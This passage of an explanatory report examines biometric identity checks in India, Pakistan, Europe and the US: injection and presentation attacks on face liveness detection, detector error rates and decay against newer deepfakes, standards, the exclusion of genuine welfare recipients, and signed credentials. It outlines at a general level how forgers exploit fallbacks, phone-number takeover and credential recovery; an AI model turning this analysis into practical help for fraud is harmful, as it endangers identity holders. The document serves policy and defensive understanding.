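| Hand-held phone accepted | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Shifted timing accepted | 77.8% | 67.8% |
| Average of the three kinds | 32.0% | 43.8% |
| Genuine users rejected | 2.37% | 0% |

The 32 per cent average gives each kind of attack equal weight, although there were three times as many shifted sequences as stationary ones. Overall, the first detector accepted 16 of the 35 attacks, or 46 per cent. It rejected all six sequences from stationary phones, but with so few, its true acceptance rate for that kind of attack could be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

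The detectors did worst on the shifted sequences, which most resemble injection. Only these sequences combine natural hand movement with video that doesn't match it, and even the best detector accepted about two-thirds of them. The stationary and hand-held sequences are presentation attacks, because the phone's camera recorded a screen.

A forger could also hold a modified phone normally while it sends false video, so the movement would be genuine. Rantahalvari and colleagues excluded this attack because a system cannot detect it from movement alone. They also note that earlier research showed how to feed false motion data to Android apps, although Android has since restricted some of these methods.

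They propose using movement only as supporting evidence, which seems right. The customer doesn't have to do anything extra, and most of the useful information came from the accelerometer, which even cheap phones usually have. That could make the method practical for Aadhaar, but someone would first have to test it with real injection attacks on many phone models.

### Does the person respond to an unpredictable prompt?

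Prompts to blink or turn can expose an injected recording, but live face swaps can follow them. Other prompts are harder to imitate. NIST suggests asking a caller to move an object between the camera and their face, which can disrupt a face swap. The European guidance described below mentions shining random patterns of light on the face and checking the reflections, which a forger would have to generate correctly as the light changed. Neither of the two studies tested how well prompts work.

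Banks can combine all these checks. If each check fails independently, the combined error rates are:

attacks accepted = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × …

genuine users rejected = 1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂) …

Here *a* is the share of attacks that each check accepts and *b* is the share of genuine users it rejects. For example, combining the camera check at its most lenient setting with the first motion detector would let through 3.2 per cent of attacks and reject 16.6 per cent of genuine users. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently, which they would not do in practice, because one modified phone could supply false data to both.

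### What the standards require

France introduced a certification scheme for remote identity checks in 2021 that includes injection tests, according to Carta. CEN published its specification in November 2024 to give European laboratories a common method. Testers look for an attack that works, check whether they can reproduce it, and rate how much effort and expertise it takes. The three levels of testing are basic, substantial and high.

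The CEN specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. It doesn't oblige any company to take the test, and it doesn't cover secure chips or other cryptographic protections, so device attestation needs a separate evaluation.

ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025) makes the test compulsory for companies that claim to comply with the standard. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, wrote it for "trust services", such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. Since February 2025 the standard has required these services to prevent and detect injection. An accredited laboratory must test their defences against the CEN specification before the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that, at the substantial or high level depending on how much assurance the service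 offers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the ETSI document the reference standard, from 19 August 2027, for checking people who receive qualified certificates, which have special status under EU law. The ETSI document does not cover opening an ordinary bank account, although a bank could choose to follow it.

ANSSI and BSI found that test specifications were not widely available and that the wording left auditors room for interpretation. They also found no equivalent standard for testing checks on video of identity documents, although a forger can inject document video as easily as face video. They recommend reading the document's chip where possible.

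ISO is preparing an international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which builds on the CEN text. Work began in January 2025, and the standard was still a working draft in June 2026. A separate ISO project on how to test deepfake detectors, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is also at an early stage.

In the United States, NIST added injection attacks to its guidelines in July 2025. Providers of remote identity checks must use technical controls to increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the video, and must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. The guidelines recommend device attestation but do not require it. Staff who check identities by video call must be trained to spot manipulated video and must use random prompts. NIST requires systems to accept less than 7 per cent of presentation attacks but sets no such limit for injection attacks.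 In March 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for assessing compliance with these rules, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

India's nearest public equivalent appears to be UIDAI's *Aadhaar Face Authentication onboarding Audit checklist version 2.0* (2026), which auditors use for organisations that adopt face authentication. It includes a control to detect rooted and jailbroken phones, as did an earlier version (UIDAI, 2025). This control addresses whether the phone is genuine, and is narrower than a CEN test, in which a laboratory tries to inject false video and reports whether it succeeded.

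It is unclear whether Pakistan has a comparable requirement. The public PTA and NADRA measures described earlier cover live-finger checks and face matching, but not the path between the camera and the server.

### Private phones and supervised devices

In 2018, UIDAI told manufacturers that only registered devices would capture biometrics and that these devices would sign and encrypt each face sample, according to Biometric Update's *Face recognition to be integrated into Aadhaar devices by July 10*. Face authentication now runs on ordinary phones that need no registration. This makes the service much easier to access, but it also means that the person being verified controls the phone.

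| | Person's own phone | Supervised government device |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the hardware | The user, who may be the forger | The agency or its contractor |
| Main defence against injection | Checks on the phone, app and camera | Locked equipment that signs its samples |
| Main defence against a false face or finger | Liveness detection | Liveness detection and an operator who can see the person |
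| Main remaining weakness | A modified phone | A dishonest operator |

ETSI requires the full set of video checks, including those for injection, when someone applies remotely, but makes them optional when specialised equipment captures the face in a controlled place with a registration officer present. NIST requires operators who collect biometrics in person to inspect the applicant's face or fingers for artificial materials.

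These protections depend on the operator being honest. A dishonest one can hold a screen up to a genuine camera, and the device will sign the sample as it would any other. The signature shows which device captured the sample and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that it came from a living face. Police allege that insiders supplied this kind of access in Ahmedabad.

UIDAI's 2025 checklist calls for operators of assisted devices to log in with multi-factor authentication. This makes it harder for outsiders to use stolen credentials, as police allege happened in Rajasthan, but it does not stop authorized operators from misusing their access.

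The remaining checks are those the operator cannot control. Liveness detection and face matching still work if the software gives staff no way to override them. Logs kept on a central server can link suspicious transactions to one device and operator, as when PTA found that a single device had activated an unusual number of SIMs. An agency can also require a second official, whom the operator does not choose, to approve sensitive changes.

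The record holder can also help detect fraud, because NIST requires identity services to notify people after a successful identity check and explain how to dispute it. This can expose a dishonest operator only if the notice goes to a phone number or address that the operator could not have changed during the same visit.

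## Who is shut out when checks become stricter?

Stricter identity checks usually stop more forgeries, but they also reject more genuine people. In India these include older people, manual labourers whose fingerprints have worn away, and mothers who no longer resemble their old Aadhaar photographs. Some have lost food rations as a result. Governments offer other ways to prove identity, but forgers can use those too.

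### Selfies taken alone or in dim light

A 2026 study by Howard and colleagues for the US Department of Homeland Security measured how much the conditions in which a selfie is taken affect nine commercial passive liveness products. All 634 volunteers took selfies on three smartphones, using an app that gave instructions and took the picture automatically. About half also took selfies with a staff member's help, once in office light and once in very dim light. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of genuine people. To meet the benchmark, a product had to reject fewer than 3 per cent of them on every phone.

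| Conditions | Products that met the benchmark | Average share of genuine people rejected | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with help | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture, no help | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8% | 2% |
| Low light, with help | 1 of 9 (11%) | 14% | 4% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. One rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66 per cent of people on one phone and 4 per cent on another. The phone model affected the results almost as much as the vendor did.

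The study measured only whether genuine people were rejected, so it does not show whether the one product that coped with all three conditions also stopped forgeries. Software that accepted everyone would have scored perfectly. Howard and colleagues warn that a company with many frustrated customers may loosen the settings, which would weaken its defence against attacks even in good light.

### Why nearly everyone rejected is honest

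Genuine users far outnumber forgers, so even a low rejection rate affects many more honest people than criminals. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks. This attack rate is assumed because neither UIDAI nor NADRA appears to publish one. The table applies it to the two products that met every threshold in the department's 2025 test, using the error rates that Biometric Update reported.

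| Product | Attacks accepted | Genuine people rejected | Genuine share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (APCER 3.3%, BPCER 4.8%) | 33 | about 47,950 | 98% |
| Paravision (APCER 1.7%, BPCER 0.5%) | 17 | about 5,000 | 84% |

The last column comes from this formula, where *p* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *a* is the APCER and *b* is the BPCER:

genuine share of rejections = *b*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

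When *p* is small, the honest group, 1 − *p*, is so large that even a small percentage of it outnumbers nearly all the attackers. If only one session in 10,000 were an attack, 99.8 per cent of the people Idemia's product rejected would be genuine. A bank officer who treated a rejection as a sign of fraud would usually be wrong.

Poor lighting increases the number of genuine people rejected, even when the number of attacks stays the same. Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical product that rejects 1.4 per cent of genuine people in office light would reject 5.4 per cent in low light. Over the same million sessions, that would raise the number rejected from about 14,000 to 54,000.

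### Failure rates in Aadhaar

Aadhaar's published failure rates mostly concern matching, which can fail even when liveness detection works. In a 2012 pilot, authentication was 98 per cent accurate for fingerprints and 99 per cent for irises, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018). Results were worse in everyday use, where 90.9 to 95 per cent of biometric authentications matched each year between 2013 and early 2018, with no steady improvement.

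In 2018, during a challenge to the Aadhaar scheme, UIDAI told the Supreme Court that about 6 per cent of 616 million fingerprint authentications and 8.5 per cent of nearly 11 million iris authentications had failed, according to Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication*. Authentication for government services failed more often than average, and its failure rate rose from 3.6 per cent in 2013 to 12 per cent in 2018, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. These figures predate UIDAI's newer software, but the more recent MicroSave guide still gives a success rate of only 81 per cent for fingerprints and irises.

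The ministry argues that a "No" from UIDAI is not a failure, because the system may have stopped an impostor or someone may have entered the wrong number. This is a fair objection to counting every "No" as an honest person turned away. But the figures don't identify impostors separately, and impostors are unlikely to account for most of a 6 or 12 per cent rate.

Counting failed attempts also does not show who fails. If every attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of failing, only about one person in 4,600 would fail three times in a row. For someone with badly worn fingerprints, the chance might be 50 per cent each time, and one in eight such people would fail all three. The same people therefore fail repeatedly. According to Bar & Bench, UIDAI told the court that more than 98 per cent of residents could authenticate with fingerprints, irises or both. If 2 per cent could not, that would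 be about 27 million of today's holders.

Age has a less consistent effect. UIDAI acknowledged slightly higher fingerprint failure rates among people over 70 but denied that success generally depended on age. In the 2024 American liveness test, the gap between older and younger volunteers appeared mainly with active products, so adding gestures or prompts to stop forgeries may make the check harder for older users in particular.

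### Food and welfare lost

Losing a ration matters more than failing a scan, but it is harder to measure. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* counted 94,030 ration cards that failed authentication in the southern state's subsidised food programme in December 2017, 92 per cent of them because the biometrics didn't match. Only 5,264 of these cards had also failed in November, so the problem was already persistent for a small share of the households.

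The strongest evidence of lost benefits comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which studied the introduction of stricter biometric requirements in India's food programme in the state of Jharkhand. It combined a randomised experiment, in which chance determines who faces a new rule first, with natural experiments, which compare outcomes around changes that researchers did not assign. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

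In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute how the researchers presented the gain. They argue that the study produced no experimental evidence that theft from the programme fell after biometric authentication began. If they are right, the evidence for the fall in corruption comes from the natural experiments, whose results are more easily distorted by other changes happening at the same time.

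The best evidence of benefits from biometric payments comes from a programme that used a state database separate from Aadhaar. A randomised trial of its smartcards, covering about 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh, found that they reduced theft and payment delays, according to Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*. The article also says that no independent study has cleanly separated the removal of fake beneficiaries from the exclusion of real ones. This makes official savings hard to interpret. A parliamentary committee said that removing 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 had improved targeting, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, but the total doesn't show how many of those households were eligible.

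India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion* reports that India's central government told states to re-verify everyone on the food programme by the end of April 2025 and warned that states that didn't could lose subsidies. Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights* describes Chunni Bai Salvi, an elderly former construction worker whose fingerprints had worn away. The ration dealer told her son that nothing could be done until she completed the biometric check, so her son supported her from his own household's 25 kg of wheat.

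Since July 2025, pregnant women, new mothers and others in India who collect rations from village childcare centres have had to pass a face check. Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 centre workers in three states for *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. One 26-year-old mother failed the check because the system compared her face with a photograph taken when she was 18. Her one-time codes went to her husband's phone, which he had taken to a building site in Delhi.

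The scale of this exclusion is uncertain. The article counts nearly half of eligible beneficiaries as "locked out" because only 27.9 million of 47.3 million had received rations through face recognition by the end of 2025. That count may include people whose centres had not fully introduced the check or gave them food without it. In June 2026 the government counted 932,322 unmatched beneficiaries out of 43.7 million, or about 2 per cent, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The share was 0.06 per cent in Karnataka and 25 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh.

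The lower official figure may also be too favourable. Some workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed and enrol others who could pass. Each removal would reduce both the total and the number of failures, which would raise the match rate. When members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all, the ministry gave no figure.

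### What the government says in reply

The government's main answer is that nobody should lose a benefit because of a failed scan. The Ministry of Electronics & IT told parliament in 2025 that the Aadhaar Act requires organisations to tell people about alternatives and forbids them to deny a service to someone who cannot authenticate. The ministry recommends face or iris authentication for people with worn fingerprints, and lists one-time codes, QR codes and comparison of personal details as other options.

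Ministries have added their own procedures. A Social Justice Ministry notification of October 2026 lets people claim benefits with other documents when Aadhaar authentication fails, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). Officials in Uttar Pradesh's Kushinagar district began accepting one-time codes from elderly ration holders the same month, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Since February 2026, the childcare centres' app has allowed other identity documents for pregnant women and new mothers, with a supervisor's approval.

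These rules protect people only if the person at the counter applies them, and the ration dealer in Salvi's case evidently did not. Official statistics can't show how often this happens. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) explains that UIDAI does not record the purpose of an authentication. It can count failures, but it can't tell whether the person was buying wheat or opening a bank account. When asked in 2025 whether it had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries had lost out, the ministry described its alternatives and mentioned no survey.

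Some alternatives to biometric checks also fail the people they are meant to help. *Aadhaar Enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* reports that one-time codes failed 18 per cent of the time in the city's ration shops, compared with 0.5 per cent for fingerprints and 2 per cent for irises. Codes are least useful to people who share a phone or have changed numbers.

### How a fallback becomes the way in

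An honest person uses a fallback when the main check fails. A forger can fail the main check on purpose, so the fallback's security matters for every account, including those of people who never need it. If *a* is the forger's chance of passing the main check and *c* is the chance of passing the fallback, the overall chance is:

chance of success = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*

In the million-session example, suppose the service offers a one-time code to everyone Idemia's product rejects. If the code fails for 18 per cent of genuine people, as in Delhi, the service would turn away about 8,600 of them instead of 47,950. If one attacker in ten controlled the victim's phone number, successful attacks would rise from 33 to about 130. The fallback would help about 400 honest people for each extra fraud, so it is probably worth offering for a bag of wheat but not for a large bank transfer. The one-in-ten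 figure is an assumption, and people whose biometrics fail may also be less likely to have a working phone.

Each alternative asks a forger for something different:

| Fallback | Whom it helps | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | People with worn fingerprints or a changed face | Control of the victim's phone number |
| Another biometric | People who fail only one kind of scan | A copy of whichever biometric is easiest to forge |
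| Personal details | People who cannot give any usable biometric | Leaked records |
| Other documents | People without a working Aadhaar record | A convincing forgery or a careless official |
| Updating the biometric record | People whose face or fingers have changed | A way to put someone else's biometrics on the record |
| A nominee | People who cannot authenticate themselves | A false or coerced nomination |

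The first three already handle a large share of the traffic. Up to March 2026, 19 per cent of all Aadhaar authentications had used one-time codes and another 19 per cent had compared only personal details, according to UIDAI. The duplicate SIM frauds in Pakistan show how a criminal can take over a phone number. NADRA's move to face recognition gives people with worn fingerprints an alternative, but faces are far more public than fingerprints. UIDAI aims to raise the biometric share of e-KYC to 70 per cent in 2026–27, ThePrint reported. That would reduce the reliance on codes but send more people through the scans that fail for manual labourers.

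Updating the record is potentially the most damaging route for an impostor to exploit. UIDAI told the Supreme Court that people whose biometrics fail can always update them, which is sensible advice for a woman whose photograph is eight years old. But if an impostor's face or fingerprint replaces hers, later checks will accept the impostor and reject her.

Other documents can serve as a fallback for people who fail a biometric check or as an additional requirement. In October 2026 a minister complained that anyone could get an Aadhaar card made within five minutes and proposed identifying welfare recipients by biometrics plus a voter card. He later said that the card would be "added" to Aadhaar, according to Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026). By mid-November the government had reportedly issued no formal order. If 5 per cent of eligible people fail the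 biometric check and, independently, 5 per cent have no valid voter card, a scheme that accepts either shuts out 0.25 per cent, while one that demands both shuts out 9.75 per cent. The article notes that a recent revision removed about 130 million names from the voter rolls, many belonging to Muslims, women and the poor, so the real losses could fall heavily on people who depend on welfare.

Limiting what a forger could gain from a fallback can make it safer. In August 2026 the Agriculture Ministry let farmers in Madhya Pradesh whose fingerprints repeatedly failed sell their crops through a nominee, according to IANS's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026). The farmer must attend in person, staff verify and photograph them, and the nominee must pass a code and a biometric check. The money goes only to the farmer's registered bank account,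 so a false nominee could not simply collect it. But because the farmer must attend, anyone too ill to travel to the procurement centre still cannot use the exception.

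## Can detection keep up, or must identity rest on signed credentials?

Detection can keep up only if developers keep retraining it, and even then it lags behind each new generator for a while. In one 2025 test, software that caught almost 99 per cent of familiar deepfakes caught only 64 per cent of those made with techniques about six months newer. Signed credentials avoid much of this problem because the verifier checks a digital signature instead of judging a picture. However, the issuer still has to recognise people when they enrol or lose their phones.

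### Why detectors fall behind

Developers train a deepfake detector on examples labelled real or fake, and the software learns whatever separates the two groups. A face swap, for instance, can leave traces where the new face meets the rest of the picture. A detector that relies on those traces fails when a model generates the whole frame, because there is no such join. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) found in *SynthForensics* that, for most detectors, the features that expose altered video barely overlap with those that expose fully generated video.

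Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

Shykula and colleagues provide the clearest recent measure of the loss. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, on clips from the same seven generators whose videos their volunteers had struggled to spot. The table compares five of the detectors on a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces and on the newer generated clips.

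| Detector | Face swaps and animated faces | Newer generated video | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 | −44.5 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 | −29.2 |
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 | −20.2 |
| DFD-HR | 81.6 | 63.5 | −18.1 |
| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 | −34.7 |

The detector that did best on the older kind of fake did no better than chance on the newer kind. GenD-PE scored highest on the new clips, but its equal error rate was 36 per cent, so a bank that set it to balance the two errors would accept about 36 per cent of fakes and reject the same share of real customers. Effort scored 13.6 on clips from one commercial generator, which means it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip.

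These clips show people speaking in studios, at podiums or to a webcam, so they are only indirect evidence about selfies. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute used material closer to an identity check, in which people talk and gesture in front of webcams. They had two versions of the collection, the second made with newer techniques.

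| Trained on | Tested on | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older version | Newer version | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer version | Newer version | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer version | Older version | 97.8% | 24.2% |

By the measure used for liveness detection, the share of fakes accepted rose from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. Just over half of the newer fakes were videos made from a single still image, a type missing from the older version, so the drop in performance reflects new kinds of forgery as well as better ones. Police allege that this type was used in Ahmedabad. The last row shows that a detector trained only on recent fakes can also make errors on older material, mostly by rejecting real people.

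### Does retraining solve the problem?

The third row of that table is the best argument for the defenders, because a fairly simple detector caught 99 per cent of the newer fakes after training on examples of them.

Catching fakes is harder when nobody has collected examples from the generator that made them. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one open-source generator and tested it on the other generators. Its average AUROC rose from 76 to 82. On one commercial generator its AUROC rose from 67 to 97, but on another it stayed at about 70. When they retrained the detector on a different open-source generator, the average fell to 72, so a developer can't easily know in advance which examples will help.

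*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes detectors trained on generators in order of release and then tested on the next one. Across 618 combinations of training method and settings, the best AUROC was only 9.4 points above chance. Leotta and colleagues found that face-based detectors lost 27 points on average when tested on fully generated people instead of older fakes. Extra training on the new videos closed the gap but made the detectors worse on the older fakes. Heavy compression lowered their scores by a further 23 points, which matters for onboarding over a slow connection.

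An earlier paper by Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), was more optimistic. It tested a detector on 14 collections from 2019 to 2025 and found that newer collections were not consistently harder, and that models trained on older but varied fakes did well. The researchers attributed this to training on real and fake versions of the same source video, which stops the software from learning irrelevant differences such as the background. But the three GenD detectors in Shykula's test, which Yermakov and Cech co-authored, came from this line of work and lost 20 to 31 points on the newest generators.

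High scores on standard benchmarks may also overstate how well detectors find forgeries. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a very simple classifier to a general-purpose video model with no training in spotting fakes. It scored 88.5 on a large collection of generated video, while the best specialised detector had scored 89.8. They suspect that such benchmarks mostly measure a general grasp of video, in which case a high score is weak evidence of skill at finding forgeries.

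Companies that sell deepfake detection argue for retraining detectors continuously. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a product from their company, BitMind, that draws on an ongoing competition between people who generate fakes and people who detect them. Later versions did better on generators that the first version wasn't trained on, with AUROC rising from 84 to 90 for images and from 86 to 94 for video. BitMind tested its own product, but it has published its testing software.

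The same paper shows that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most deepfakes when it is set to flag few real users. On deepfake videos that had circulated on social media, the product's AUROC was 82, higher than that of the best commercial rival. When Miyachi and Uys set it to flag only 1 per cent of real videos, it caught 24 per cent of the fakes. At these rates, in 10,000 sessions that included 100 deepfakes, it would catch 24 of the deepfakes and wrongly flag 99 genuine people.

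A developer's default threshold can make a detector perform worse. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. Commercial services had the best median result. Some detectors ranked images well by how suspicious they were but made poor decisions at their default threshold, much as Dermalog's fingerprint software did in 2025. Accuracy alone would have hidden this, because a program that called every image fake would have been right 79 per cent of the time.

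Liveness detection has an easier task, because it can also look for traces of a printout or screen. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports tests on each type of attack after training without that type. The average of the error rates for accepting attacks and rejecting genuine people was only 3.4 per cent across all types. It was below 0.2 per cent for printouts and some masks but 9.2 per cent for recordings replayed on a screen, the type closest to an AI-made video held up to a camera.

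### Who gains from the contest?

UIDAI's chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, called this a cat-and-mouse game in September 2026 and said UIDAI sees "hundreds of attacks every day", Business Standard reported. His description of an unending contest fits the research better than the ministry's 2025 claim that Aadhaar's face check was safe against "any" video replay.

Defenders have several advantages. They write the capture app and can demand evidence from the phone as well as the picture. They see many attempts, so they can notice the same face under several names or one device that opens dozens of accounts. They can also combine checks that fail in different ways. In Shykula's study, the generator whose clips fooled volunteers most often was among the easier ones for software to detect, so a person and a program together should catch more than either alone.

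Attackers choose when and where to try, and they need only one success. Defenders also learn mainly from the forgeries they catch, so the best fakes are the least likely to be included in the next round of training data.

Much depends on whether the defender can recognise a forger who comes back. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, and after each failure the defender identifies and permanently blocks the forger with probability *d*. Then:

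chance that the forger eventually succeeds = *a* ÷ [*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*]

If 2 per cent of attempts succeed and the defender never blocks anyone, a patient forger is certain to get in eventually. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of blocking the forger after each failed attempt, the forger's chance of ever getting in falls to 29 per cent. If the defender has a 50 per cent chance, it falls to about 4 per cent. Linking attempts by the same forger can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the detector.

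But a forger blocked by one bank can try another. With a 4 per cent chance at each of 20 lenders that share no information, the chance of getting into at least one is about 55 per cent. The group in Hong Kong approached 20 banks and lenders. A national register can count failed attempts against one person's number wherever they take place, which no single lender can do.

UIDAI currently limits where in the world people can authenticate, but wants to relax this control because more Indians are travelling and living abroad. Business Standard noted that this would create security risks, since forgers abroad could then try to authenticate too.

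### How a signed credential works

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one.

1. The issuer, such as a passport office, confirms who the person is and collects their details and photograph.
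2. The holder's phone or card creates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one in a protected chip. The issuer signs the details together with the holder's public key, which ties the credential to that device.
3. When a bank asks for proof, it sends a random number that it has never used before. The device signs this number with its private key and returns it with the credential.
4. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the credential and the device's signature on the random number. It also checks that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not cancelled it.

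If *D* is the person's details, *H* the holder's public key and *r* the random number, the bank needs two valid signatures:

issuer's signature on (*D*, *H*), and holder's signature on *r*, checked with *H*

The first signature fails if anyone changes a letter of the name or swaps the photograph. The second fails if a forger has copied the credential but does not have the device. The random number stops a forger from reusing a recorded reply. No step requires software to decide whether a picture looks real.

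Not every signed document includes the second signature. Where it is missing, a perfect copy works as well as the original.

| Credential | How the holder proves possession | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | The chip signs or uses its own key, if the issuer included that feature | Most countries issue passports with chips |
| Aadhaar's printed code or file | It provides no such proof | Any holder can use it |
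| Mobile driving licence | The phone signs with its own key | More than a dozen American states issue them, under an international standard from 2021 |
| EU digital identity wallet | The phone, or secure hardware linked to it, signs | EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026 |

A passport chip holds the details and photograph from the main page, and the issuing country signs them. A bank's app can read the chip through a phone held against the passport, which gives it a trustworthy photograph to compare with the customer's selfie. If the chip lacks its own key, the app can confirm that the data is genuine, but not that it is reading the original chip rather than a copy.

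Anyone can photocopy Aadhaar's code, so the bank must still compare the person with the signed photograph. UIDAI's app also lets people share only some of their details. Kanchwala (2026), in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents*, reports that Mishra compared this to proving that you are over 18 without handing over a photocopy of your whole card. Sharing less also reduces the number of shops and offices that hold full copies, a source of stolen data in both India and Pakistan.

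The European wallet is meant to carry several documents, including driving licences and diplomas. Banks and many other private services will have to accept it by the end of 2027. Even with that deadline, it is unclear how many people will use the wallet, and each government still has to confirm who someone is before issuing one. The French and German agencies' warning about injection attacks concerned that identity check.

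The United States has no national identity card. Kimery (2026) reports in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* that NIST, Congress and the Treasury are nonetheless all moving toward cryptographic digital identity, because AI fraud and mass data breaches have exposed the limits of checking documents.

### What a signature cannot settle

Signed credentials end only one kind of identity fraud. If the service always checks the signature, a customer can no longer pass off an altered document or one made with an image generator.

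An issuer's signature covers whatever is on record, even if it is false. If a corrupt operator enrols a false person, as police allege happened in Rajasthan, the resulting credential is valid and banks will accept it. The same is true of a passport issued with a blended photograph. Better signatures make false enrolment more valuable to criminals because fewer people will question the document.

**A stolen or borrowed phone.** The second signature shows that the right device is present, but the bank relies on the phone to check who unlocked it. A thief who knows the PIN can answer the bank's request correctly, and so can a relative in a household that shares one phone. Theft is still much harder to scale than forgery because the thief needs a separate phone for each victim. By contrast, Pakistani investigators say they recovered the biometrics of 600,000 people in a single raid.

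**A willing or deceived holder.** Some people sell access to their accounts, and others approve a request they don't understand, like the villagers at the alleged fake health camps near Delhi. In both cases, the credential and the person are genuine. AI agents could worsen this problem. Kanchwala reported that Mishra expects that within three years people "may delegate it to agents" instead of authenticating themselves. Jitendra Gupta, founder of the fintech Jupiter and a member of the same panel, suggested giving each agent narrow permissions, such as sharing only an address and photograph with a hotel. That would limit the damage from a misled agent, but the hotel would learn only that the holder had authorised the software.

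**Recovery.** When someone loses, breaks or replaces their phone, the issuer has to identify them again and sign a new key, because the old private key should be impossible to copy. If the issuer does this with a selfie, a forger who can pass the face check gets a real credential tied to the forger's own phone. The system is then only as strong as the face check it was supposed to replace. The alleged Ahmedabad fraud followed the same pattern, with a phone number instead of a credential.

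But credentials do make the face check much rarer. Suppose all 1.34 billion Aadhaar holders had a credential and a fifth of them replaced their phone each year. UIDAI would handle about 730,000 recoveries a day, compared with 100 million authentications now. If one recovery in 1,000 were a forgery, there would be about 268,000 attacks a year. Forgers would take over about 4,600 identities if the check accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks, as Paravision's did in the American test, and about 96,000 if it accepted 36 per cent, as the out-of-date detector did in Richings' study. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and forgers might well concentrate on recovery once other routes had closed.

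An agency can be much stricter about activating a new phone, which happens once every few years, than about a check that happens at every shop counter. It can wait a day or two before it does so, send a warning to the old phone, or require a visit to an office. Each of these measures also makes it harder for an honest person who has just lost a phone to reach their bank account.

Some people lack a suitable phone for holding a signed credential. Mishra said in September that people had downloaded UIDAI's app nearly 60 million times. Even if every download were by a different person, that would be about 4.5 per cent of Aadhaar holders. Many of the people biometric checks already reject are elderly or poor and are less likely to own a modern phone. A chip card would remove the need for a phone, but every shop and office would need a reader, and the government would have to issue more than a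 billion cards.

As long as people without phones need another way to prove their identity, the older checks have to stay, and forgers can choose to attack those instead. A bank could reduce the risk by allowing larger transfers only with the stronger, signed credential. That would protect most of the money but leave people without phones with a more limited account.

### What AI has found in the cryptography itself

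Signed credentials also assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing its unreleased AI models. The flaws are mathematical and as old as the cryptography itself, according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

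Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day solve the mathematical problems behind most of today's public keys. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the US government's call to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

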